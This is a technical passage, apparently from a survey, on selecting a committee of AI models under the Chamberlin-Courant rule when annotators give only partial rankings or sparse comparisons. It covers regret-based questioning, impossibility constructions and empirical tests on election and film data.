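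The greedy version's guarantee depends on how large the conditional regret is at each step, compared with the gain that the ordinary greedy algorithm would make at that step with complete rankings. If the regret is always 0, the committee matches what the ordinary algorithm would pick, so the 63% bound applies. If the regret is never more than a fifth of that gain, the committee achieves at least 55% of the best score, and if it is never more than half, at least 39%. A developer can check this only after running the algorithm, and needs a lower bound on the gains because they depend on the missing answers. Lu and Boutilier suggest that earlier surveys or purchase records might supply one.

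### Which annotator to ask next

Regret can also guide which questions to ask next. Lu and Boutilier's strategy compares the current committee with the alternative committee that could outscore it by the most, then looks for the annotator and question that could reduce that difference most. It skips annotators whose contribution to that difference can't fall any further.

In the example, eight annotators have no more information to give, and the other five are equally useful to ask. Each of the five has a term of −1 when the developer compares the committee {A, B} with {B, C}. If one of them puts D second, that term becomes −2 and the maximum regret of {A, B} falls to 0. The developer can then stop asking, without knowing how the other four rank B, C and D.

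If the first annotator instead puts B or C second, the maximum regret of choosing A and B stays at 1, but the maximum regret of choosing B and C falls from 4 to 3. After four such answers, the maximum regret for B and C is 0, because the fifth annotator could at most make A and B tie with them. The developer can then stop and choose B and C. Four answers are therefore always enough, and one is enough if the annotators' answers match the original complete rankings.

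Lu and Boutilier mainly use pairwise comparisons, in which case the developer would ask the annotator to compare D with B and then, if D wins, with C. Asking directly for a second choice might be easier. Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026), in *Query-Based Committee Selection*, propose several ways to put a cost on such questions. They treat each question as a request to sort some options into ordered groups of set sizes. A top-three ballot, for example, has three groups of one and a final group for everything else. One of their formulas is

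cost = options × groups × (1 − variance of the groups' shares)

By this measure, a pairwise comparison takes 4 units of effort and picking the best of three takes about 5.8. Asking for the second choice therefore takes less effort than two comparisons but more than one, and one is enough if D loses to B. The formula reflects assumptions about mental effort, so a developer would do well to time real annotators before relying on it.

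A developer can stop asking questions before regret reaches 0. The maximum regret of the current committee is the most that any number of further answers could improve the choice. For A and B, that is 1 point out of a possible 39, which may not justify contacting the five annotators again. New answers can only rule out completions, so they never raise the exact minimax regret.

Knowing when to stop is harder with the greedy version. Lu and Boutilier stop when the last model added has a conditional regret of 0, which worked well in their tests but can be too early. With the five short ballots, B has a conditional regret of 0 once A is on the committee, because the developer already knows that B is the best partner for A. But the maximum regret of A and B together is 1, because B and C might be a better pair.

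The test can also continue when a committee already has zero regret, although Lu and Boutilier state that a positive value at the last step rules this out. Suppose there are two copies of each of the thirteen complete rankings, but one annotator hasn't said whether A or D comes first, and another hasn't said whether B or D does. The algorithm picks D and then can't determine whether A or B is the better partner, so it keeps asking, even though A and B are already certain to be the best pair. For a small menu, calculating the exact regret is safer.

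### Answers other than truncated rankings

The method accepts any set of pairwise preferences that doesn't contradict itself. One of Lu and Boutilier's examples has four options and two seats. Two annotators prefer *w* to *x* and *x* to *y*, but have said nothing about *z*. A third prefers *y* to *w*, and *x* to *z*. The scoring conventions for truncated rankings don't apply to these answers, but regret can still be computed. The safest pair is *w* and *z*, with a maximum regret of 2, compared with 3 for *w* and *x*.

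The committee includes *z*, even though nobody has said anything in favour of it, because it could be the first choice of two annotators. For the same reason, minimax regret could select a model mainly because few people have tried it. The method doesn't account for how likely each completion is, so a developer with good evidence that *z* is unpopular would need to ask annotators about it or use a method that includes probabilities.

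If an annotator says only that *x* is their third choice, pairwise preferences can't express this, because the two better options are unknown. Asking for the first, second and third choices in order avoids the problem. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no complete ranking fits all three answers, so the developer must ask again or discard one of them. Such cycles are a practical concern when people judge individual responses rather than whole models, since a weaker model sometimes writes the better response.

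A low regret also doesn't show that a committee is fair to different groups, since even the committee chosen from complete rankings can leave out a majority's first choice. Other researchers choose questions with a different aim. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025), for example, uses a limited number of questions per voter to find a committee that meets a condition of proportional representation.

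When annotators have made very few comparisons, the regret is too high to be of much use. Suppose a developer chooses three of twenty models without asking the annotators anything. In the worst case, each annotator's representative is their eighteenth choice and a rival committee contains their first, a difference of 17 points out of a possible 19. If an annotator then says that they prefer B to C, and B is on the committee but C is not, C cannot rank above every committee member, so the worst case for that annotator falls from 17 points to 16.

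## Proofs about how much annotators must be asked

The regret stays high after a single comparison partly because the method uses worst-case assumptions and partly because the answers contain too little information. If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can reliably find the Chamberlin-Courant committee, even with unlimited annotators. Two comparisons from the same annotator, or one choice among three options, can provide much more information.

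### What annotators supply

LMArena users compare two responses at a time, some of them once and others many times. Haghtalab and colleagues note that the site often draws a new pair of models for each prompt, even within one conversation, and counts each vote as a separate contest. The site ranks models without regard to who voted.

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, has richer answers. Participants hold up to six conversations, and in each they score responses from up to four models to their opening prompt. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses PRISM because it links judgments to individual raters and their demographics, which few public datasets do. The paper compares scores only within one turn of a conversation, since a rater may use the scale differently in other turns. Four different scores still give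 a full ranking of four responses, which is equivalent to six pairwise comparisons by the same person.

For Community Alignment, a dataset Meta released in 2025, annotators saw four responses at once and chose the best. The dataset contains nearly 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 annotators, or about 60 each, with an identifier for every annotator.

Other datasets contain several opinions on each pair of responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two of them: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Both were originally released with only combined labels, but the individual labels showed that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even when cases with only ties or slight preferences were excluded. Such data can show which responses divide people, but a developer needs several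 judgments from each person to find out which annotators share tastes.

### Models an annotator never saw

If a developer treats sparse comparisons as truncated rankings, a vote for B over C becomes the ballot "B, C", which puts every model the annotator never saw in last place.

The error can be large. Suppose a developer shows the thirteen annotators from the earlier example only B and C, and ten pick B while three pick C. Under pessimistic scoring, the committee of B and C gets 39 points, the highest possible score, because every annotator appears to have their first choice. The committee of A and D gets 0. Under the complete rankings, B and C would get only 29 points, fewer than A and D with 31 or A and B with 33, so B and C win only because the developer chose to show that pair.

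Averaged and optimistic scoring don't solve this, because they still place A and D below C. If all twelve completions of a vote for B over C are equally likely, B averages 2.33 points, A and D average 1.5 each, and C averages 0.67. The unseen models belong between the two that the annotator saw.

A related problem is that some pairs appear more often than others. LMArena chooses pairs that should reduce the uncertainty in its scores, then weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of showing that pair. The weighting stops common pairs from dominating the pooled ranking, but it doesn't provide the information the Chamberlin-Courant rule requires about how one person's preferences fit together.

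### Two populations with the same pairwise totals

The six-model example from Haghtalab and colleagues shows how much this matters. Its first population is the one split 60 to 40 between alphabetical order and the reverse. The second has ten groups of equal size:

- *a, b, c, f, d, e*
- *c, b, d, f, e, a*
- *c, d, a, f, b, e*
- *a, e, b, f, d, c*
- *b, e, d, f, a, c*
- *a, d, e, f, c, b*
- *a, d, e, f, b, c*
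- *b, c, e, f, a, d*
- *b, c, e, f, d, a*
- *a, c, d, f, e, b*

For every pair of models, exactly 60% of people in each population prefer the alphabetically earlier one. The two populations therefore also have the same Borda totals, which run from 30 points per ten people for *a* down to 20 for *f*.

Under the Chamberlin-Courant rule with six models, a first choice is worth 5 points, so ten people can give a committee at most 50.

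| Committee of three | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 38 | 50 |
| *a*, *b*, *f* | 50 | 47 |

In the first population, the committee of *a*, *b* and *c* gives six people their first choice and four people their fourth, for 6 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 38 points. Any committee with both *a* and *f* gives everyone their first choice. In the second population, only the committee of *a*, *b* and *c* gives everyone their first choice. If *f* replaces *c*, then of the two people in ten who rank *c* first, one gets their second choice and the other gets their third, which lowers the total by 3 points.

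No committee is best in both populations, so no rule that uses only pairwise totals can always find the Chamberlin-Courant winner. Collecting more votes of the same kind would make the totals more precise but wouldn't show which population produced them. If these were the only two possibilities, the committee of *a*, *b* and *f* would be the safer choice, since it scores at most 3 points below the best committee, while *a*, *b* and *c* could score 12 below. But other populations could produce the same totals.

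The developer can tell these populations apart by asking each person just two questions, one comparing *f* with *a* and the other comparing *f* with *b*. In the first population, 40% choose *f* both times. In the second, nobody does, because everyone who prefers *f* to *a* also prefers *b* to *f*. The developer can see this difference only by keeping each person's answers together, because in both populations 40% choose *f* on each question.

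### How many options to show at once

A developer can also avoid the ambiguity by showing people more options. An annotator's representative loses one point for every model ranked above it, and those are exactly the models that the annotator prefers to the whole committee. With m models, the average Chamberlin-Courant score of a committee W is therefore

(m − 1) − Σ (share of annotators who prefer z to every member of W)

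where the sum runs over every model z outside the committee. For the thirteen annotators and the committee of A and B, three people prefer C to both members and three prefer D to both, so the total is 39 − 3 − 3 = 33. The same shares determine whether a committee is locally stable. Local stability limits the largest of them, whereas the Chamberlin-Courant rule minimises their sum.

To estimate one of these shares, a developer can ask people to choose the best model from the committee plus one outside model, and count how many choose the outside model. A committee of k models requires choices among k + 1 options, so a committee of two requires choosing the best of three. Each person can answer a single question, and nobody needs an identifier.

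Choices among fewer options aren't enough in general. Suppose four annotators rank three models, and there are two seats:

- One ranks them *a, b, c*.
- One ranks them *a, c, b*.
- One ranks them *b, c, a*.
- One ranks them *c, b, a*.

For every pair of models, two annotators prefer one and two prefer the other. The rule must select *a*, because two annotators rank it first and only one ranks each of the others first. If *a* and *b* swap places in every ranking, all the pairs still split evenly, but the rule must now select *b*. Likewise, swapping *a* and *c* means it must select *c*. Any model a developer leaves out based on pairwise totals could therefore be the one that half the annotators rank first.

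Haghtalab and colleagues use a general version of this construction to show that even full rankings of every set of k models aren't enough to determine whether a committee of k satisfies proportionality for solid coalitions. No randomised method can be right with a probability above k/(k + 1) in every case. The construction also shows that such rankings can't identify the Chamberlin-Courant committee in general. There are k + 1 serious contenders and k + 1 populations that give the same rankings, but in each population a different contender has the most first places and must be on the committee. So k models at a time are too few for an exact result in general, and k + 1 are enough.

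In Community Alignment, annotators pick the best of four responses. This is therefore the right kind of question for choosing a committee of three, provided that the responses come from a fixed pool of models. But a choice on one prompt shows which model the annotator preferred for that request, and they may prefer a different model overall. Such data would measure how well a committee serves people who can switch models from one request to the next.

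The number of possible sets is another obstacle. Twenty models form 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four. At a thousand answers per set, choosing a committee of two would take more than a million answers. If the developer first narrows the pool to eight models, there are only 56 sets of three and 70 sets of four.

### A stable committee from limited comparisons

Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the number of questions by aiming for an approximately stable committee instead of the one with the highest score. Their method adapts a 2020 algorithm by Jiang, Munagala and Wang that requires full rankings. In outline, it works as follows:

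1. Set aside half the seats and construct a lottery over committees of that size. The lottery must be stable: for any model, the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn committee is at most 1 divided by the number of seats.
2. Choose a committee from the lottery that satisfies most annotators. It satisfies an annotator if it is at least as good for them as a random draw at least a quarter of the time.
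3. Remove the satisfied annotators and repeat the process for the others with half as many seats.
4. Continue until the seats run out, then combine the committees.

The bound of 16/k comes from adding up the rounds. The first round has k/2 seats, so a random annotator prefers a given outside model to a random draw with probability at most 2/k. A satisfied annotator who still prefers that model to the chosen committee must prefer it to at least a quarter of the draws. At most a fraction 8/k of annotators can do so, because a larger fraction would push the overall probability above 2/k.

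The lottery always includes a committee that leaves at most a quarter of annotators unsatisfied. The second round therefore covers at most a quarter of the annotators with half as many seats, which adds at most 4/k. Later rounds add at most 2/k, 1/k and so on, so the total stays below 16/k.

The developer doesn't know how each person ranks the committees, so the developer asks people to compare the chosen committee with a sample of randomly drawn committees. The number of pairwise comparisons per person grows roughly in proportion to k, and only with the logarithm of the number of models. Sampling error weakens the guarantee, raising the factor of 16 to about 19 with an error setting of 0.01 and to about 39 with 0.05. But the 0.01 setting requires about 25 times as many comparisons as the 0.05 setting.

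The proof also leaves out constants that matter in practice. In one simulated run with twenty models and five seats, the method sampled 18,540 people. The median person made 38 comparisons, and the most anyone made was 98. A perfectly consistent person can rank all twenty models with at most 62 well-chosen comparisons, so the method saved the typical person about two-fifths of the work but asked some people for more comparisons than a full ranking would have required. It should save much more with large pools, since sorting two hundred models takes roughly 1,250 comparisons.

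The method assumes that people answer consistently, and it chooses each question based on earlier answers. A developer therefore can't run it on an existing dataset, and even the paper's test based on LMArena votes needed simulated users.

### Approvals on a small part of the pool

Choosing questions in advance is also a serious disadvantage when people approve or disapprove of options. On some deliberation websites, participants write tens of thousands of statements, and each person votes on only a few. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2023), Halpern, Kehne and colleagues asked whether a site can still pick a small set of statements that represents everyone.

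Huang and colleagues report that the 2023 paper found that the number of questions an adaptive method needs grows almost in proportion to the number of statements, m, if each question covers about as many statements as there are seats. A method that fixes its questions in advance may need at least on the order of m¹¹ questions. At that rate, doubling the statements multiplies the questions by about 2,000.

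Some arithmetic helps explain why. If a site has 1,000 statements and shows each person 20 at random, about one person in 2,600 sees any given pair, and one in 146,000 sees any given three. A site that adapts to earlier answers can stop showing unpopular statements and show the promising ones together. The m¹¹ figure describes the worst case, and real opinions may be much easier to learn. Still, a developer with a large pool of models should use the first answers to decide what to show later annotators.

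Huang and colleagues study what a developer can learn by showing two options and asking which of them a person approves, if any. For a committee of two, this is enough to apply the approval version of Chamberlin-Courant exactly:

people covered by x or y = approvals of x + approvals of y − approvals of both

With three seats, it can fail. Consider two groups of four annotators who judge models *x*, *y* and *z*.

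| Annotator | Group 1 approves | Group 2 approves |
|---|---|---|
| First | *x* | *x* and *y* |
| Second | *y* | *x* and *z* |
| Third | *z* | *y* and *z* |
| Fourth | *x*, *y* and *z* | None |

In both groups, each model has two approvals and each pair of models has one person who approves both. We therefore can't tell the groups apart from pairwise approval totals, even though the three models cover everyone in Group 1 and only three of the four people in Group 2.

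Huang and colleagues propose a family of rules that need only these pairwise answers. At one end, the rule maximises total approvals. Towards the other end, it approaches Chamberlin-Courant by giving less credit for extra approved members. If a rule depends only on how many members each annotator approves, and has to work from single and pairwise totals alone, the credit for j approved members must take the form

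j − c × j(j − 1)/2

where c sets the penalty for overlap. At c = 0, this counts total approvals. With two seats and c = 1, it is exactly Chamberlin-Courant, because one approved member and two approved members both earn 1 point.

The approximation to Chamberlin-Courant gets rougher as the committee grows. If an extra approved member must never lower the score, c can be at most 1/(k − 1). With three seats, one, two or three approved members then earn 1, 1.5 and 1.5 points, while Chamberlin-Courant gives 1 point in each case. With ten seats, a second approved member still adds about 0.9 points, so the rule gives much less priority to annotators who approve of no one on the committee.

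Pairwise questions can do more when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose the models lie on a line from cautious to permissive, and each annotator approves one unbroken stretch of it. Huang and colleagues prove that pairwise questions are then enough to guarantee a strong form of justified representation for committees of any size. If the developer knows the order of the models, the number of different pairs to ask about grows in proportion to the number of models. Otherwise it grows with the square of the number of models, though twenty models still form only 190 pairs.

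Another result applies when annotators fall into at most s types, and annotators of the same type approve the same models. Questions about s models at a time are then enough to reconstruct the whole pattern of approvals. Huang and colleagues conjecture that pairwise questions are enough for justified representation when there are no more types than seats. If they are right, this would suit a developer who expects three or four broad groups of users and plans to offer a model for each.

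### Finding hidden groups of annotators

Developers rarely know in advance which groups their annotators belong to. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes several attempts to infer these groups from comparisons, and these attempts depend on assumptions about how a person's preferences for different responses are related.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each response as a list of numbers describing its features. Each annotator attaches a weight to every feature and prefers the response with the higher weighted sum. From one comparison per person, a developer can work out the population's average weights and so find the response with the highest average value, but can't tell how widely the weights vary.

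For example, suppose half the people in one population want long responses and half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In a second population, half want formal responses and half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Both populations split evenly between a long, formal response and a short, informal one, and also between a long, informal response and a short, formal one.

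When the same people answer both questions, the two populations give different pairs of answers. In the first population, each person chooses the long response both times or the short response both times. In the second, each person chooses one long response and one short one, because they choose by formality. A developer with two seats should offer a long and a short model to the first population, and a formal and an informal model to the second.

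Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of weights, given enough people. From that distribution, a developer can estimate how much people would value any set of responses. Like Chamberlin and Courant, they value a set by each person's favourite response in it, but they use the weighted sums instead of Borda scores. They then approximate that value with a polynomial to find a set that is close to the best.

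The result doesn't need k + 1 options because it assumes that a person's choice between one pair of responses carries information about their view of other responses. It also assumes the developer can write pairs of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. If people's preferences don't follow weighted sums, or the features leave out something they care about, the recovered groups could be wrong. With two answers per person, the developer can learn the mix of people in the population but not much about any one person, so two answers may be enough to choose the models but not to route each user to the right one.

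Annotator identifiers are therefore worth keeping. Ge and colleagues say that developers typically collect comparison data without them. If annotators already make several comparisons each, storing an anonymous code with every answer would add the missing information with almost no extra work.

Another way to get that information is to ask how strongly people prefer a response. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough if it also shows whether the preference exceeds a set strength. In the example, a long and a short response of equal formality would produce strong preferences in the first population and weak ones in the second. MultiPref already asks annotators whether their preferred response is slightly or significantly better. But annotators may differ in how strong a preference must be before they call it significant, and the proof assumes the same threshold for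 everyone.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about choices among three options. It assumes that the values people attach to responses follow a joint normal distribution, which allows liking one response to be correlated with liking or disliking another. If all responses have the same average value, people split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are, so pairwise choices give no information about the correlations. Best-of-three choices determine both the averages and the correlations, up to a common shift and scale that don't affect anyone's choices.

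One step in the proof shows what the third option adds. For options *i*, *j* and *k*,

P(*i* above *j* above *k*) = P(*j* above *k*) − P(*j* is the best of the three)

Best-of-three and pairwise choices together therefore give the frequency of every ranking of three options. The researchers then combine the results for different sets of three to cover the whole pool. They don't need every possible set, because a number that grows roughly with the square of the pool size is enough. But a normal distribution describes gradual variation and would fit two sharply opposed camps poorly.

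Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis deal with separate groups more directly, and their paper's title refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", meaning judgments on three options. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that when groups differ systematically, two-way labels can mix the groups' preferences so that no analysis can separate them without further assumptions. Their method alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training a model for each type. A developer could use these models as candidates for a committee.

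Annotators may split evenly without belonging to opposed groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and when it comes from forcing a choice on people who have no clear preference. One model is enough if everyone is indifferent, but the developer may need two if there are two opposed camps. Letting annotators call a tie, as MultiPref does, helps distinguish these cases.

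Any groups these methods find may also differ more in style than in values. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of disagreements by hand and found that response length was a factor in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Safety was a factor in 16% of those from MultiPref and none of those from HelpSteer2.

### Reducing many rankings to a few

A developer who knew everyone's rankings could build a few reward models to represent them, instead of choosing from an existing pool. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat each reward model as a ranking of responses and ask how well k rankings can represent a whole population.

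One standard, pairwise proportionality, requires that if at least t/k of the annotators prefer one option to another, at least t of the k rankings must also prefer it. Another, positional proportionality, applies the same idea to how often an option appears in the top one, top two and so on. In the example with thirteen annotators and two rankings, the rankings A, D, B, C and B, D, A, C meet both standards. D comes second in both, so this summary preserves its broad appeal, while a Chamberlin-Courant committee of A and B leaves D out.

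Positional proportionality and a version of proportionality for solid coalitions can always be achieved, but pairwise proportionality sometimes can't. For any k of at least two and any population of at least k + 2 people, there is a set of rankings those people could hold for which no k output rankings achieve it. The paper's example with four people and two output rankings uses 24 options, and a computer search found no counterexample of that size with seven or fewer options. Failures may therefore be rare when there are few options, but a few consistent reward models may be unable to reproduce the pairwise shares even when those shares are known exactly.

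All these results assume that every annotator gives a complete ranking. The paper leaves open whether similar guarantees are possible with partial rankings, and what structure the preferences would need to have.

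## Tests on real and simulated ballots

Whether partial rankings are enough depends on how much structure people's preferences have, which is an empirical question. Three sets of experiments have tested the Chamberlin-Courant rule on incomplete ballots, using data on council elections, films, sushi and computer-generated voters. None of them involves AI models.

### Scottish council elections

Scottish council elections have used the single transferable vote since 2007, and the ballots are public. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) describes a collection of 1,070 contests from four election years, with 3,718 seats and nearly 5.5 million ballots. The median contest had 4,863 voters. According to Bardal and colleagues, most contests had six to nine candidates for three or four seats, which is about the scale of choosing a few models from a shortlist.

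Graham-Squire and colleagues found that 13.2% of these voters ranked every candidate, 14.0% ranked only one, and 58.0% ranked fewer candidates than there were seats.

They then counted how often each rule broke their three criteria for removing ballots. Chamberlin-Courant provably meets the first two, so it never broke either. The third protects the other winners when ballots for some winners are removed. Chamberlin-Courant broke it in 23 or 28 contests (2% to 3%), depending on how the rule scored unlisted candidates, while the other rules broke it in 104 to 199 (10% to 19%).

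Apart from the proven zeros, these counts are lower bounds. A violation occurs when removing a set of ballots changes the committee in a forbidden way, and there are far too many sets to try them all. With seven candidates and three seats, 64 different ballots list only losers. If ten voters cast each of them, there are more than 10^66 ways to choose how many of each to remove. Graham-Squire and colleagues therefore used a heuristic search, which tries only some of the removals. Every violation it found is real, but it may have missed others.

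The search may also have missed more violations under one rule than under another, but it would have had to miss at least 76 contests under Chamberlin-Courant to account for the whole gap. A more serious limitation is that a contest counts as a violation no matter how many ballots must be removed to produce one. A developer who deletes a small batch of suspicious rankings therefore probably runs less risk than these percentages suggest, under any of the rules.

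Scottish ballots are also easier to work with than most annotators' data would be. If a voter lists one of seven candidates and there are three seats, a randomly drawn committee includes that candidate 43% of the time. If an annotator lists one of twenty models, a random committee of three includes that model only 15% of the time, so the convention for unlisted options matters much more. Scottish voters filled in their ballots for the single transferable vote, which never lets a lower choice hurt a higher one. They might have listed fewer candidates under Chamberlin-Courant with pessimistic scoring, where adding a lower choice can hurt a higher one.

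Graham-Squire and colleagues also checked proportionality for solid coalitions. Chamberlin-Courant can fail this test in theory, but it never did in the Scottish data when a group needed a full 1/k of the voters to claim a seat. However, the test is easy to pass. Bardal and colleagues found that every possible committee passes in 27.5% of the contests, because no group is large and united enough to claim a seat. Even a rule that fills each seat by a separate single-winner election, which lets a bare majority take every seat, failed in only nine of the 1,070 contests they tested.

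Local stability would be a harder test. At least one committee fails it in 99% of the contests, and most committees fail it in 61%. Nobody seems to have counted how often Chamberlin-Courant passes. Bardal and colleagues left the rule out of their comparison. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron, 2026) reports the first tests of Solid Coalition Refinement on real data, but it also omits Chamberlin-Courant.

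### Cutting complete rankings short

The Scottish data can't show whether short ballots produce a worse committee, because nobody knows how the voters would have ranked the remaining candidates. Bardal and colleagues completed the short ballots artificially to study this for other rules. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* instead started with complete rankings and cut them short to test Chamberlin-Courant and Monroe.

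Each simulated election had 1,000 voters and a committee of 4 from 20 options, 10 from 100 or 20 from 100. The researchers cut every ranking to its top places, ran their algorithms on the shortened rankings and scored the resulting committees. They repeated this 50 times for each possible ranking length.

The researchers used pessimistic scoring and divided the total by the score possible if every annotator were represented by their first choice. This measure is cautious because a representative ranked just below the cutoff would be worth almost as much as one just above it. A committee chosen from short lists scores at least as well on the complete rankings as it does on this measure.

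The table gives the length of list at which the better algorithms reached their best scores.

| Committee | Rankings | Share of each ranking needed | Number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | Computer-generated | About 40% | 8 |
| 4 of 20 | Netflix films | About 8% | 1 or 2 |
| 10 or 20 of 100 | Netflix films | At most 3% | 3 |

Scores on the film data were already high when the algorithms were given only 3% to 5% of each ranking, which for 20 films means just each person's favourite.

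The result for 100 films is stronger than it looks. A representative in a voter's top three earns at least 97 of the 99 possible points, and an unlisted one earns none, so the score is almost the same as the share of voters with a top-three film on the committee. A high score is possible only if many voters share the same few favourites. If rankings were uniformly random, a thousand voters listing three films each would mention every film about 30 times. Even the ten most popular films would appear on only about 400 ballots, so three places per ballot would be far too few for a high score.

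How far the film result applies to annotators therefore depends on whether their favourites are as concentrated as the film viewers' were. The researchers' data preparation probably exaggerated that concentration. Netflix users had rated films from one to five, and on average each had rated about 200 of 18,000. For each set of 300 films, the researchers took the 10,000 people who had rated the most of them, then extended each person's ratings to a full ranking using the ratings of people with similar tastes. This makes people's rankings look more alike than their actual preferences are. It may also have affected the tops of the rankings, because someone who gives five stars to thirty films hasn't said which three are best.

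The computer-generated rankings have the opposite weakness, in that nobody holds them, but they do show how the answer varies with the population. The researchers used three kinds:

- Uniformly random rankings, where every order is equally likely.
- An urn model, where voters tend to copy earlier voters. At the setting used, 1,000 voters end up with only about 80 different rankings.
- A mixture of five Mallows models. In a Mallows model, rankings scatter around a central one, and a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of options it puts in a different order from the centre.

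The last of these most resembles a population of annotators split into a few camps. The paper doesn't plot the curves for it because they were almost identical to those for the urn model.

High scores also need a benchmark, because it is hard to score badly when there are many seats. The researchers ran smaller elections with 100 voters, ten options and complete rankings, in which they could compute the best committee exactly. A version of the greedy algorithm that keeps the 15 best partial committees at each step matched the best score to two decimal places on every kind of data. The table gives that algorithm's scores as a share of the score if every voter were represented by their first choice. The last row is calculated from the average place of a random committee's best member and holds for any rankings.

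| Rankings | 3 of 10 options | 6 of 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix films | 97% | 99% |
| Sushi | 92% | 98% |
| Urn model | 90% | 98% |
| Uniformly random | 85% | 96% |
| Any rankings, committee drawn at random | 81% | 94% |

With six seats, a carefully chosen committee beats a random one by only two to five percentage points. With three seats, the gain is up to 16 points, and it is largest where tastes overlap most. A random committee is therefore a better baseline than zero for a developer judging whether short lists are good enough.

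A committee's score can also stay high while its members change, and users will notice which models they are offered. Ayadi and colleagues tested this for the Borda rule, which is Chamberlin-Courant with one seat. For each setting, they generated 1,000 elections from a single Mallows model, shortened every ranking, gave unlisted candidates the averaged score and checked whether the winner stayed the same. The table shows how often it did, with seven candidates and 500 voters. The dispersion φ runs from 0, where everyone agrees, to 1, where rankings are uniformly random.

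| Dispersion | Voters list one candidate | Voters list two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.7 | 100% | 100% |
| φ = 0.8 | 96% | 99% |
| φ = 0.9 | 77% | 87% |
| φ = 1 | 40% | 58% |

Adding voters helps only if their rankings agree to some extent. Going from 100 voters to 500 raised the success rate for one-name ballots from 77% to 96% at φ = 0.8, but made no real difference at φ = 1. In larger tests on uniformly random rankings, with 1,000 or 2,000 voters, Ayadi and colleagues always found at least one election in which anything less than complete ballots gave the wrong winner.

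The loss in points is probably small in such cases, because random voters leave the candidates nearly tied. Short ballots work best when voters roughly share a single ranking, but then one model would serve most people well without a committee. The mixture of five centres is a better guide to a divided population, and there the smaller elections needed ballots with up to eight of the twenty places filled.

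### Asking selected questions

If a developer can go back to annotators with questions, fixed-length lists may waste effort, because every annotator ranks the same number of models whether or not those rankings could change the committee. Lu and Boutilier tested how much effort their regret-based questioning saves.

Lu and Boutilier began each run with no information about the rankings of 100 voters. Their program asked for one comparison at a time, took each answer from the voter's real ranking, and stopped when the last member of the greedy committee had a conditional regret of 0. One set of rankings came from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, from which the program chose three. The other came from the 2002 election in Dublin West, which had nine candidates, and the program filled four seats in this test. Lu and Boutilier averaged the results over 20 random samples from each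 set.

Before voters answer any questions, maximum regret is 7 points per voter for sushi and 5 for Dublin West. The table shows how many comparisons per voter it took to reduce regret. The last row gives the most comparisons that an efficient sorting method needs to rank everything, and is not from Lu and Boutilier.

| | Sushi | Dublin West |
|---|---|---|
| Selected questions, regret near 0 | About 10 | About 8 |
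| Selected questions, regret 0 | About 20 | About 15 |
| Random questions, regret 0 | 25 | 22 |
| Complete ranking, Lu and Boutilier's estimate | 34 | 29 |
| Complete ranking, efficient sorting | 22 | 19 |

Asking selected questions saves 40% to 50% of the work of a complete ranking, as Lu and Boutilier estimate that work. Their estimate multiplies the number of options by its logarithm, which gives more comparisons than good sorting methods need. Compared with efficient sorting, reaching certainty about the committee saves only about two of 22 comparisons for the sushi data and four of 19 for the Dublin data. A developer who insists on zero regret might as well collect full rankings, which can be reused if the number of seats changes.

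The worthwhile saving comes from stopping early. Ten comparisons per person for sushi and eight for Dublin West are less than half of what sorting requires, and after that many, no other committee could be much better. With random questions, regret fell far more slowly over this middle stretch. Since regret describes the worst case, the committee may well have been the best one some time before the program could confirm it.

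The method's shortcuts did little harm. The greedy committee almost always had the smallest possible maximum regret, although a new answer occasionally led the algorithm to make a worse choice. Conditional regret stayed within 0.41 points per voter of the true maximum regret for sushi and 0.24 for Dublin West. In further tests with a single Mallows model, the method needed fewer questions when voters agreed more, much as Ayadi and colleagues found for short ballots.

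Two features of the design make the method look better. First, the Dublin voters came from the 3,800 people out of 29,988 (13%, almost the same share as in Scotland) who had ranked all nine candidates. People who rank everyone may know more about the candidates, or hold different views, than those who stop after two. Second, the simulated voters never made a mistake. A real annotator who compares two language models on a handful of prompts will sometimes pick the one they would like less in the long run, and the method treats every answer as final.

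Asking questions one at a time is also slow. Twenty questions for each of 100 people means 2,000 questions in sequence, with a new calculation each time. In their 2020 paper, Lu and Boutilier suggest asking many voters at once, which would take fewer rounds but might collect some unnecessary answers. They developed a framework for analysing that trade-off in an earlier paper. They leave open the risk that the questions reveal enough about other people's preferences for a group of voters to manipulate the result.

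### Options that voters never saw

These experiments address different practical questions. The Scottish counts bear on whether a committee stays the same when a developer discards bad ballots. The truncation tests bear on how long a list to ask for, and the questioning tests on how to use a limited number of comparisons. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, Chamberlin-Courant's stability when ballots are removed doesn't indicate how much score is lost when every ballot gets shorter.

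All three also assume that voters could have given an opinion on any option. Scottish voters saw every candidate's name on the ballot. In the truncation tests, the options missing from a voter's ranking were always ones the voter liked less than those listed. In the questioning tests, the program could ask any voter about any pair.

Sparse comparisons break the assumption that annotators rank their top choices. Suppose an annotator ranks three of 100 models. If these are the annotator's top three, as in the film experiment, they include the favourite. If a website picked the three at random, the chance that they include the favourite is 3%. The finding that three places are enough therefore can't be extended to an annotator who has tried only three models.

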